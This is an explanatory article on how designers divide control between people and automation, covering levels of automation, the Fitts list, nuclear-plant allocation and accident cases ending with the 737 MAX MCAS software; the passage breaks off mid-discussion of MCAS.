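# Dividing control between people and automation, and how a bad division causes failures

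## What does it mean to give control to a person or a machine?

When designers divide control between people and automation, they decide who acts, who can stop an action, and whose command prevails when a person and a machine disagree. Aviation and nuclear power have dealt with these decisions for decades, while carmakers, stock exchanges and government offices came to them later. Most researchers who study the subject work in human factors, the study of how people use equipment. They call the choice of which tasks go to people and which to machines *function allocation*. Since the 1950s they have proposed several methods for making that choice, but none is generally accepted.

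Few automated systems run unattended. Inagaki (2005) explains in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen to a system over its lifetime, so someone has to be there to complete the design by handling what they missed. But that person may have no power to act, or may have the power but not the time to use it.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

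With ordinary cruise control, the driver gets the car up to 110 km/h and presses a button. The car then holds that speed, uphill and down, until the driver touches the brake pedal, which cancels the system. One could fairly say that either the car or the driver controls the speed, because in everyday use "control" can mean at least four things.

*Ability* is having the skill and the means, including time, to do the task. Simple cruise control can hold a speed more steadily than most drivers, but it cannot detect a stationary lorry. A driver who is awake can see the lorry and brake for it if it is not already too close. The ability of either the driver or the machine can therefore change from one second to the next.

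*Authority* is what a person or machine is allowed to do, and designers assign most of it in advance. Cruise control may work the throttle while it is on, but it may not turn itself on. The driver may work the throttle, turn cruise control on, and brake at any moment. Authority to control the speed is therefore separate from authority to change who controls it. *Control authority* is the right to decide what the system does, together with a working means of doing it. A driver whose brake pedal has come loose from its linkage still has the right to brake but no longer has control authority over braking. The party whose command prevails in a disagreement has *final authority*. With cruise control, that is the driver, because pressing the brake pedal overrides it.

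In the narrow sense, a person or machine has *control* of a car's speed while monitoring it, choosing a correction, making it and checking the result. When a car climbs a hill on cruise control, the machine controls the speed and the driver controls the steering. The driver still has authority over the speed but is not using it.

*Responsibility* means having a duty to see that things go well and being to blame if they do not. The driver normally has it for the whole journey, including when the machine is working the throttle.

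A sound design keeps these four in proportion. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than either. A driver who has fallen asleep has full authority and responsibility but no ability, while a passenger who spots a lorry first has some of the ability but cannot brake. Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, make the same separation for students who work with AI tools: noticing an error does not give a student permission to override the system, and formal authority does not prove competence. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that if an emergency left too little time for any person to decide and act, it may be unwise to hold the operator responsible merely because the operator had full formal authority. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control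 over Effective Systems*, relate the same four terms, along with autonomy and accountability, to meaningful human control, a phrase now common in debates about weapons and AI.

A person and a computer can both have control at the same moment. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in distinguishing sharing control from trading it. When a person and a computer share control, they work on the same function at the same time. The computer may extend what the person can do, as power steering does. It may reduce the person's effort, as when a lane-keeping system adds a little torque to the steering wheel. Or the two may split the function into parts, as with cruise control, where the driver steers and the computer controls the speed.

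When a person and a machine trade control, one has the whole function for a while and then the other does. Airline crews do this on every flight. Pilots usually control both the sideways and the vertical path at take-off, often leave the vertical path to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take back either during the descent. Inagaki points out that permanently assigning each function to one party would allow only four aircraft designs (pilots control both paths, automation controls both, or each controls one, in either arrangement), and none would be practical.

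### The person as supervisor

The usual arrangement in a modern cockpit or control room is called *supervisory control*, which Sheridan did most to establish. A computer runs the process while a person plans, monitors and intervenes. Typically, two layers of computing sit between the person and the process. The layer nearer the person takes instructions in something like the person's own terms ("climb to 10,000 feet"), reports the state of the system and raises alerts. It passes detailed commands to the second layer, which reads the sensors and moves the valves, motors or control surfaces many times a second.

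Sheridan divided the person's work into five phases, which Inagaki summarises. The supervisor first *plans* what has to happen over some period and with what resources. The supervisor then *teaches* the computer what it needs to know for that period, *monitors* the automatic action to check that it follows the plan, *intervenes* in an emergency or when the planned task is complete, and afterwards *learns* from what happened.

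Suppose an operator on a ship wants a robot arm on the sea floor to take a nut off a bolt. Planning the task is easy, but teaching it to the computer takes more thought. The operator guides the arm to the nut once so that the computer can store the position, then instructs it to grip the nut, turn it half a turn and pull gently. If the arm meets resistance, the nut is still on the thread and the computer should repeat the turn. If it meets none, the job is done. The operator then watches the arm work and can press a stop button if needed. If the thread has rusted solid, the arm will meet resistance on every pull, and the program will keep repeating the turn until someone notices and stops it.

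Inagaki (2016), in *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving*, applies the same five phases to a car that steers and keeps its speed by itself while the driver watches the road. He notes problems with the two phases that matter most for safety. Monitoring is boring because a highly reliable system seldom fails, and intervening is hard because the driver has to decide at once with poor information. Learning can also go wrong. In one of his examples, a driver assumes that the lane-keeping system will work anywhere because it has worked perfectly for months, although that experience has taught the driver nothing about junctions. At a junction, the system loses the lane markings and takes the car into the oncoming lane.

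In 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* already described a growing class of jobs like this, which gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In the terms used above, such an operator always has responsibility and authority but rarely has control.

### A scale of ten levels

The best-known scale for how much of the deciding a computer does is the *levels of automation*. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their arms. The levels run from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. The table paraphrases the shorter version that Sheridan published in 1992. Its right-hand column uses an exercise from Inagaki's 2016 lecture, in which a self-driving car is ten seconds away from conditions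 it cannot handle and the question is what it should tell the driver.

| Level | What the computer does | How the car might hand back control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything | |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Warns that it will reach its limits in ten seconds |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Gives the warning and asks the driver to take over |
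| | ***Up to level 5 the person has final authority; from level 6 that no longer holds*** | |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Gives the warning and announces that it will then switch off |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards | Switches off, then reports that it has done so |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it so decides | Switches off with no message |
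| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | |

Inagaki places the end of the person's final authority between levels 5 and 6. A person at level 6 can still veto an action, but silence has a different effect. If the person is busy, confused or asleep, nothing happens at level 5, whereas at level 6 the computer goes ahead. How much this matters in practice depends on how long the person has to veto and what state they are in. With a minute to veto, an alert operator is close to level 5, while a distracted one with two seconds is effectively at level 7. People have long disputed whether a machine should ever work above level 5, and Inagaki is among those who think it sometimes should. He and two colleagues also added a level 6.5, at which the computer announces an action and immediately carries it out. It is meant for emergencies that leave no time for a veto but in which an unannounced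 action would startle the person.

The right-hand column shows that a car whose automation switches off without alerting the driver is at level 9, even though the driver does all the driving from that moment. People who use the scale often miss that the number describes who made one particular decision, here the decision to change who drives, and who learned of it, rather than how much work the machine does. Calling a whole car or aircraft "level 7" is therefore nearly meaningless unless one specifies which decision is at that level.

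### Four stages at which to automate

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set a separate level of automation for each stage. They wanted the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

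Inagaki illustrates the stages with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, as it worked in 2005. To acquire information, TCAS sends out a radio query at 1030 megahertz, and nearby aircraft reply at 1090 megahertz with data it uses to calculate their position and altitude. To analyse the information, it tests range and altitude to determine whether another aircraft is a threat. If so, it selects a climb or descent and co-ordinates with the other aircraft's TCAS so that the two do not move in the same direction. The pilot carries out the fourth stage, the manoeuvre itself. TCAS issues the instruction to climb or descend typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilot should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

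Acquisition and analysis are almost entirely automatic. Inagaki puts the choice of manoeuvre at level 4, where the system suggests a single option, because pilots could disregard the advice if they were sure it was wrong. The pilot was responsible for carrying out the manoeuvre.

A fighter aircraft's automatic ground-collision system deals with a similar danger but divides the last stage differently. It warns the pilot to pull up and does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard enough. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes over and flies the recovery, which Inagaki describes as a rise from level 4 to level 6. Cars offer the same choice between a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both can use the same sensors and software to judge danger, so the first two stages are identical. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that the warning prevents a crash only if the driver heeds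 it in time. The automatic brake works without the driver, but if it brakes on a safe road by mistake, the car can be hit from behind.

Looking at the early stages separately also shows how much a machine can determine before anybody makes a choice. Inagaki gives the example of an engine that catches fire during take-off. Even if the sensors detect the fire correctly, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to a height such as 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which it is too late to abort. Designers delay the bell to avoid distracting the crew at a critical moment, which is probably wise. But the pilots, who still have final authority, are then making decisions without information that the designers chose to delay.

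A committee of the US National Research Council used the four stages when it advised on new air traffic control systems. By Sheridan's account, which Inagaki quotes, the members argued at length and then recommended heavy automation for acquiring and analysing information, while human controllers would make the decisions with some computer aids. Pilots would carry out those decisions, mostly by handing the task to their autopilots.

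### Can automation and human control both be high?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels have done harm. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that a single line from "the person does everything" to "the computer does everything" makes any gain in automation look like a loss of human control, so designers believe they must pick a point on the line. He sees the same mistake in the car industry's separate scale, which has six levels, from 0 to 5. Sheridan had some sympathy with the complaint. He remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than anyone had expected.

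Shneiderman's alternative has two axes, one for automation and one for human control. A mousetrap is low on both. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano is high in human control and low in automation, and people like it that way. An airbag is high in automation and has no human control, since nobody could react in time. His everyday example of something high on both is a phone camera. It sets the aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user frames the picture, previews the result on the screen, and touches another spot if the camera has focused on a bush instead of a face. A single scale from human control to automation can't represent this camera, which does far more than an old manual one while giving its user at least as much control over the photograph.

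The camera can combine high automation with high human control because its user has time to look, can see the result before committing to it, and can discard a bad picture. None of this is true of an airbag, so there the trade-off between automation and control that Shneiderman dislikes is real. He accepts this, and places pacemakers and anti-lock brakes in the same corner of his diagram as the airbag, with a demand for very careful design and testing. Some who have adopted his diagram are stricter. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats high autonomy with low human control as a fault in itself, and gives the example of trading algorithms that can unsettle a market before any trader is able to react, which leaves the trader with no real authority. That is a fair description of trading, but as a general rule it would also count the airbag as faulty.

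It is harder to say what "human control" measures on the two axes. Shneiderman's most detailed example, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, is a pump that gives hospital patients painkillers, with one version for each corner. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose. A more automated pump sets the dose based on the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, none of which detects how much pain the patient feels. A third version lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more, with a lockout (a rule that blocks a command unless set conditions hold) that prevents another dose for six to ten minutes and caps the total over one to four hours. The version he prefers keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, explains the limits to the patient, and reports to a control centre that monitors hundreds of pumps.

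Shneiderman reasonably rates that last pump high on human control, because the patient decides when to ask for a dose and understands what the machine is doing. But the patient cannot exceed the limit, so the hospital staff and engineers who set up the machine have final authority over overdose. A person can therefore have plenty of control in Shneiderman's sense without final authority on the point that matters most. His diagram does not show this, just as the ten levels do not show the camera, and the two tools measure different things. Shneiderman is also a little unfair to the four-stage model when he says its underlying message is that full automation is the goal, since its stated purpose was to help designers decide how much to automate.

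He concedes that there is still no objective measure of either axis. In an exchange with the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the older models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, because that behavior involves more than information processing. Sheridan, quoted from the same debate in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, doubted that function allocation could ever become a science and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. It seems best to treat the levels, stages and axes as vocabulary for stating exactly what a design does, without judging whether it is any good.

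There is more agreement about final authority than the dispute over diagrams suggests. Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, calls AI systems possible collaborators, provided people keep the leading role and ultimate authority over them.

### In, on and out of the loop

In everyday discussion, people often reduce all this to three phrases. The loop is the cycle of seeing what the process is doing, choosing an action, taking it and seeing the result. A person is *in the loop* when the cycle cannot finish without them, as at level 5, where the computer waits for approval before acting.

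A person is *on the loop* when the machine runs the cycle by itself while the person watches and can step in. Sendfull's *Principle #1*, a newsletter for designers, applies the phrase to robots and AI agents that make and carry out their own decisions under supervision. A driver using cruise control is on the loop for speed but still in the loop for steering.

*Out of the loop* has two meanings. In debates about weapons, it usually describes a design in which nobody can intervene. In human factors, it describes a person who is nominally supervising but has lost track of the process or lost the skill to run it. Inagaki lists the usual effects of keeping a function at a high level of automation all the time: manual skill fades, attention drops, and the operator loses a clear idea of the situation. This can happen even if the designers have not taken away any of the operator's authority. For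 this reason, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation as a possible way to keep operators involved enough to keep track of the process.

Some designs also let the driver stop watching. At level 3 on the car industry's scale, Inagaki explains, the driver need not monitor the road but must take over within a certain time when the car signals. A driver who has been reading and gets ten seconds' notice has to look up, find the other traffic and the edge of the lane, and work out the reason for the signal before beginning to steer.

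## How can the division of control build failure into a system?

At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did this. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to turn up the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the air.

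No component had failed, and Sheridan and Nadler (2006) point out in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* that more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. The instruction looks prudent because it keeps the computer from making a fault worse and calls for a person's attention, but it also kept the cooling water flowing at its current rate in every fault, including a combination that nobody had considered.

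### How designers hand out the tasks

The best-known method of dividing control is to compare the abilities of people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. One chapter contained eleven statements about what people did better and what the machines of the day did better.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
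|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
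| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Human factors researchers call this the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who takes it literally will automate whatever machines do better and assign everything else to people. In a pharmacy, a machine would count the tablets and the pharmacist would judge whether two prescriptions clash. De Winter and Dodou (2011) report in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique.

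In *leftover allocation*, designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, without comparing the abilities of people and machines. This often gives the same result as comparing abilities, but it automates any task a machine can do, even if a person does it better. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe the usual result as an incoherent collection of duties that happened to be too difficult to automate. This is one of the ironies of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made famous.

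Designers can also allocate by cost, giving each task to whichever party does it acceptably for less money. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* reports that most methods compare capabilities first and treat cost, regulations and workers' health as secondary, but budgets can matter much earlier. Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, writes that older American nuclear plants must reduce operating and maintenance work to survive in a changed energy market. They also have to choose among approved commercial control systems that allow only a limited number of configurations. In that case the supplier has decided much of the allocation before the plant's own engineers begin.

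Allocating tasks by cost can leave a ship with enough crew for an average day but too few for the worst one. Lee and Seppelt report that automation let cargo ships and tankers sail with 8 to 12 crew members, compared with the 30 to 40 needed forty years earlier. Automation saves the most work on the open ocean, which was already the easy part of the voyage. The same small crew then has to handle the ship in port, where there is more to do and automation helps less.

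### The quarrel over the Fitts list

Kovesdi collects the main criticisms of the list: people and machines often cooperate on a function instead of one of them doing all of it, nobody can assign a function sensibly without knowing its context, and the entries are out of date. The last criticism is clearly right. By 2006, Sheridan and Nadler thought that machines still lacked only inductive reasoning and judgement, and AI has since begun to do both.

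Jordan raised a deeper objection in 1963, which de Winter and Dodou recount. To compare a person with a machine, the designer has to describe the person's work in terms that suit a machine. Once the description is exact enough, an engineer can build a machine to do the work, so the comparison always pushes designers towards removing the person. Fitts had noticed the same paradox, and in 1962 he called his own list-making "trivial and somewhat misleading".

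De Winter and Dodou still defend the list, but as a scientific theory that explains how people have divided tasks, rather than as a guide to what an engineer should do next. As a theory, it does well on six standard tests, including simplicity and agreement with observed data. In aviation, robotics and cars, machines have taken over routine and repetitive work, while people still do the diagnosis and planning.

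This defence is weaker than it looks because routine tasks are also the easiest to automate. Leftover allocation would have produced much the same pattern, so the data fit both explanations. Even if a theory correctly predicts what designers do, that does not show that their choices were wise.

De Winter and Dodou are more convincing when they defend the 1951 report as a whole, because much of the later criticism is fair to its list but not to the rest of the report. Its contributors advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. They warned that a pilot who relied on the autopilot might lose some manual skill. They also distinguished four arrangements, from fully automatic control to human control with machine aids, 27 years before Sheridan and Verplank published their ten levels.

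### Why a machine is not a spare person

All of these methods encourage designers to see the system as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject this view. They argue that counting who does what cannot work, because the important effects of automation are changes in the kind of work people do. People have to adapt their skills and routines to the machine. Dekker and Woods would instead ask how to make people and machines get along together.

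Lee and Seppelt give three examples. When paper mills automated, operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms and lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had used to judge the process. New radar systems on ships took over much of the plotting and let an officer follow more vessels at once, so the officer needed a better grasp of the rules for giving way. Yet 75% of the questions in the US Coast Guard's radar exam still tested skills that the equipment had made unnecessary. Drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to go faster and follow more closely, which is one reason the brakes have not improved safety as much as engineers expected.

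When forecasting how safe a new system will be, a designer may take the old accident rate, subtract the accidents that people caused while doing the task that is now automated, and call the remainder the new rate. This leaves out the errors that the new work will bring. Sheridan and Nadler trace this mistake to the belief that automation simply replaces people, so that removing the people who make errors must reduce failures. In their account, people remain in the system as supervisors.

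De Winter and Dodou reply that designers get no explicit answer from theories of co-operation between people and machines about whether to automate a particular function, and that researchers can hardly test these theories. They cite a colleague, Lintern, who thinks that anyone who abandons the allocation question can't expect engineers to listen. This seems right, since somebody has to decide whether the computer or the operator opens the valve. But the designer also has to decide what the operator will see and hear while the computer does it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed the harm on inappropriate feedback and interaction, not on too much automation. If he is right, a division of tasks that is safe with good displays can be dangerous with poor ones.

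### What nuclear designers use now

Nuclear regulators have had to ask which of these ideas still hold, because new reactor designs rely much more on automation. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers work published after 1983, the date of the research that the agency's guidance is still mainly based on. The team screened 8,729 sources and kept 123. More than 39% of these offered purely qualitative methods, such as expert discussion and descriptive categories, and nearly 25% offered quantitative ones. Most of the others mixed the two.

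Both this review and *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from the same year, start with the questions of whether full automation is mandatory, for instance because safety demands it, and whether it is achievable. The designer can settle on full automation at this point only if both answers are yes. The NRC staff think this is very rare, so most tasks need some division of control.

Few of the 123 papers cite the Fitts list, but its logic persists. Nearly all the papers that discuss keeping people in the loop recommend leaving decisions to humans and routine work to machines. However, Fitts and his colleagues credited people with detecting faint signals and perceiving patterns, whereas current authors usually assign perception and identification to machines. One reason the reviewers give for leaving decisions to people is that machines cannot yet exercise judgement and expertise,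 but this reason weakens as AI improves. Another is that people who make the decisions stay alert and keep their skills, and better machines do not weaken this reason.

The papers overwhelmingly favour moderate automation, which the reviewers place at levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This recommendation is less settled than it sounds, because Inagaki thinks the person loses final authority partway through that range. The evidence is also limited because the reviewers left out research on driving, which they considered too unlike process control, and dropped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, relying on reference lists to find the papers they had missed.

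Guidance for applying all this is limited. Kovesdi notes that the official methods suit new plants designed from scratch, focus on safety systems rather than power production, and have few published examples of real use. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) has since tried to provide examples, with lessons from its work on plant upgrades with the operator Constellation Energy.

### The argument from an incomplete list

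All these methods share a limit, which follows from Inagaki's remark that operators complete the design. Before a system goes into service, its designers decide how it will respond to each situation they have thought of. Sooner or later a situation arises that they did not think of, often a combination of two that they did, as when a gearbox warning came just after a charge of catalyst. The machine keeps applying its rules, which may do no harm or may leave a reactor with too little cooling. The rules cannot correct a harmful result, because they are producing it. The correction has to come from outside them, usually from a person who can see what is happening and has a working means of changing it. On this argument, a system without such a person is safe only if its designers thought of every situation.

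That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a machine can get through an unforeseen situation by luck or because its default action causes no harm. For example, a lift can stop whenever a sensor gives an odd reading, without identifying the cause. Engineers call a condition in which a system can fail without hurting anybody a *safe state*, though a stopped lift can still endanger a passenger having a heart attack. A designer who gives nobody the power to intervene is therefore betting that every unforeseen situation will turn out harmless or end in a safe state.

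Adding a person does not guarantee that the system can handle what its designers failed to foresee. The designers chose that person's displays and controls from the same incomplete list of tasks, so an operator who notices the reactor overheating can do nothing with a cooling valve that only the computer can move. An operator who can move the valve may still turn it the wrong way. De Winter and Dodou quote two critics of the Fitts list, Hancock and Scallen, who call the allocation problem "chronically underspecified" because designers never know enough about the situation to describe every task in advance.

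### A calculation with invented numbers

Whether a person with an override makes a system safer depends on how often each of these things happens. A simple formula shows the trade:

accidents per operation = e × p × (1 − r) + w

An operation might be one flight or one batch of chemicals. The chance that an unforeseen situation arises is *e*, and *p* is the chance that the machine mishandles it badly enough to cause an accident. The chance that a person then steps in and prevents the accident is *r*. The last term, *w*, is the chance that a person causes an accident by overriding a machine that was right.

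Suppose, for illustration, that an unforeseen situation arises once in 100,000 operations and that the machine mishandles half of them. If nobody can intervene, *r* and *w* are both zero and the system has 5 accidents per million operations. A person who rescues nine out of ten mishandled cases reduces that to 0.5 per million, but adds *w*. The override helps only if *w* is below 4.5 per million. The table keeps *e* at 1 in 100,000 and varies the other assumptions.

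| Case | p | r | w, per million | Accidents per million, machine alone | Accidents per million, with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person, fallible machine | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Person who often overrides wrongly | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 10.5 |
| Skilled person, better machine | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Person out of practice, fallible machine | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |

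The row with the better machine counts against putting a person in charge on principle. The person is as skilled as in the top row, where they prevented 70% of the accidents, but this machine mishandles only a tenth as many surprises, and the person more than doubles its accident rate. The bottom row shows a problem with the opposite principle, because a person who only watches a machine tends to lose the skill to rescue it. Improving the machine can therefore remove both the need for the person and the person's ability to help.

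The hardest number to find is *e*, the rate at which a system meets situations its designers did not think of. Investigators can roughly count wrong overrides from accident records, but they have to estimate *e*, for example from older systems, and designers who are confident in their list of situations will tend to guess low. If *e* is really 1 in 1,000, the machine alone has 500 accidents per million, and the skilled person is worth having unless *w* exceeds 450 per million. So the case for a person with an override is strongest where a system is new or its surroundings are unpredictable, and weakest where long experience has shown that surprises are rare.

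The formula ignores ordinary breakdowns that the designers foresaw, and it gives the person the same chance of success in every emergency, whether there are two seconds to act or twenty minutes. Inagaki has analysed the choice between human and machine authority with a fuller model. But even this rough formula shows that the arguments to "keep a human in control" and to "remove the human error" both depend on quantities, which people often leave out.

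### Five kinds of bad division

The formula also assumes one machine, one person and no doubt about whose command prevails. An expert panel at the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre, urged designers to define the roles, responsibilities and authorities of people and automation at the outset. If designers define these badly or not at all, the division can go wrong in five ways. Sheridan and Nadler's collection of cases has an example of each.

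Sometimes the division of control leaves nobody able to correct an error. At the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona, a judge who meant to give a Canadian competitor 9.7 pressed the wrong key and entered 8.7. She saw the mistake and tried to re-enter the score, but the software would not accept a change, and the referees let the wrong score stand. The designers had evidently not provided for judges who mistyped scores.

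Sometimes a person has the authority to intervene but cannot do so effectively. In 1994 an ATR-72 airliner picked up ice near Chicago, more on the right wing than on the left. The autopilot countered the aircraft's tendency to turn right without the crew knowing. When it reached the limit of what it could correct, it disconnected, as its designers intended, and the aircraft rolled sharply right with its nose down. The pilots had the authority to fly the aircraft throughout, but by the time they had to take over, they could not recover. A designer might have estimated *r* at 0.9 for such a crew, but in these conditions it was close to zero.

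Two parties may also share control with no rule about which has priority. At one steel plant, accidents clustered at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that told transport workers the state of the furnace stopped working, and it stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. When two controllers cover the same process, both may instead act, each without knowing what the other has decided. The controllers can be people, machines or one of each.

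A person may be responsible for a failure without having authority over its cause. In February 2000 a healthy woman who had just given birth died of a morphine overdose from a patient-controlled pump. Nurses had long reported that such pumps were hard to program, and estimates of the deaths from programming errors ranged from 65 to 650. The lawsuit over her death nevertheless blamed the nurse and the hospital, and the manufacturer reportedly maintained that the pump was safe if used as directed. The nurse was held responsible for the setting but had no say in the design that made a wrong setting easy. The formula does not capture this kind of failure, which does its damage slowly because the people who could fix the cause feel less pressure to do so when others take the blame.

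Finally, people may be able to bypass a protection that should hold. A Japanese uranium plant had a tall, narrow mixing column, whose shape stopped uranium from collecting in a large enough amount to start a chain reaction. To save time, the staff began using a wide, bowl-like vessel instead, a shortcut that the quality assurance department had approved but safety management had not. When two workers poured in the last of the liquid, a chain reaction began. It took 20 hours to stop, and both men died.

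These failures call for opposite remedies, because the Olympic judge needed more power over the machine and the uranium workers needed less power over the vessel. A rule that the human always makes the final decision would have helped the judge but done nothing to restrain the workers. A rule that protections always prevail would have restrained the workers but left the judge without help.

### How one review apportions the causes

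Sheridan and Nadler did their review for NASA at the Volpe Center, to draw lessons for a new American air traffic system. Of the 38 events it covers (the abstract counts 37), twenty involved aircraft, six involved ships, cars or spacecraft, five happened in industrial plants, and seven happened elsewhere, including one with the remote control of a video recorder. For each, they judged whether the cause lay in the design of hardware and software, in procedures, in management or in training.

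Of the 38 events, 29 had more than one of the four types of cause. Only the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had all four. Maintenance workers had left pipes from the emergency water tanks blocked. A relief valve was stuck open, but a light showed that the computer had commanded it to shut. The operators then cut back the emergency water because they had been trained never to fill the system to its limit. Sheridan and Nadler conclude that in almost every case the problem was poor design of the combined human and machine system, and that no amount of training can make up for it.

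Their sample supports this less firmly than the tally suggests. The headings reflect the reviewers' judgement. They chose only failures, so they have no count of the flights on which an override or an automatic protection saved everybody. A few cases have little to do with automation, such as one in which a hospital scanner's magnet pulled a steel oxygen bottle out of a nurse's hands and into a child. They also do not list a bad division of control as a separate cause, so they count it under design in one case and management in another. The review is good evidence that badly divided control contributes to accidents, but not of how often it does.

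The causes an investigator finds also depend on how far back they look. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted a radio beacon called Rozo, and the captain typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Sheridan and Nadler reproduce seven explanations of that keystroke. An investigator could blame the captain for not checking the entry with the other pilot, the computer for not showing that the beacon was far away, the chart for printing a letter that the computer's database assigned to another beacon, or the lack of a worldwide standard for such databases. All of these can be true together, and each points to a different person who could have prevented the crash.

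The review also lists observations from the researcher Asaf Degani, whose 2004 book supplied several of the cases. One observation is about pilots and operators who must decide in an emergency whether to switch the automation off. Disasters have happened both when they switched it off and their manual recovery was wrong or too slow, and when they left it on and it could not handle the emergency.

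## What happens when a machine acts and nobody can stop it?

Pilots can decide whether to switch off an automatic system only if they know it exists. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, while its crew tried to counteract software that their manuals did not mention. In March 2019, the same software caused an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people, four months after the US Federal Aviation Administration had issued a procedure for dealing with it. Both crews had some means of stopping the software, but neither used them early and fully enough to save the aircraft.

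### What the software did

The 737 MAX is an older airliner fitted with larger engines. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's tests showed that the new engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already steep. If this angle exceeds the wing's limit, the wing stalls and loses lift. US rules don't allow the control column to become lighter to pull as an aircraft nears a stall, and the MAX was likely to break them. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee KNKT's report on the Lion Air crash, gives a second reason: MCAS made the MAX handle so much like the previous 737 that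 its pilots needed no simulator training.

MCAS worked through the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. An electric motor slowly tilts the whole stabilizer. Pilots trim the aircraft by running this motor with switches on the control wheel until the aircraft holds its path without any pull on the column. The column moves the elevator, a hinged flap on the back of the stabilizer. A pilot can use the elevator to counter a small trim error but not a large one.

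The software ran only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The aircraft's two flight control computers took turns running it, flight by flight, and each read the angle of attack only from the sensor on its own side. If the reading passed a threshold, the computer tilted the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, up to a set limit. The pilots could stop or reverse this with their trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, the computer began a new nose-down command. A faulty sensor can read high for an entire flight, so the commands could keep repeating.

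### How one sensor came to be enough

At first MCAS could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 degrees nose-down. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help near a stall at low speed, which took more stabilizer movement, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. KNKT calculated that two full commands would move the stabilizer to its physical stop if nobody corrected them.

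Boeing's safety analysis did not keep up with the change. The FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the aircraft. Their report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found no documented safety analysis of any version of MCAS later than the one that held only high-speed values. Boeing's engineers considered high speed the critical case, and they did not regard MCAS as new because a military tanker already had a version of it. They also concluded that repeated false activations would be no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to restore the trim each time.

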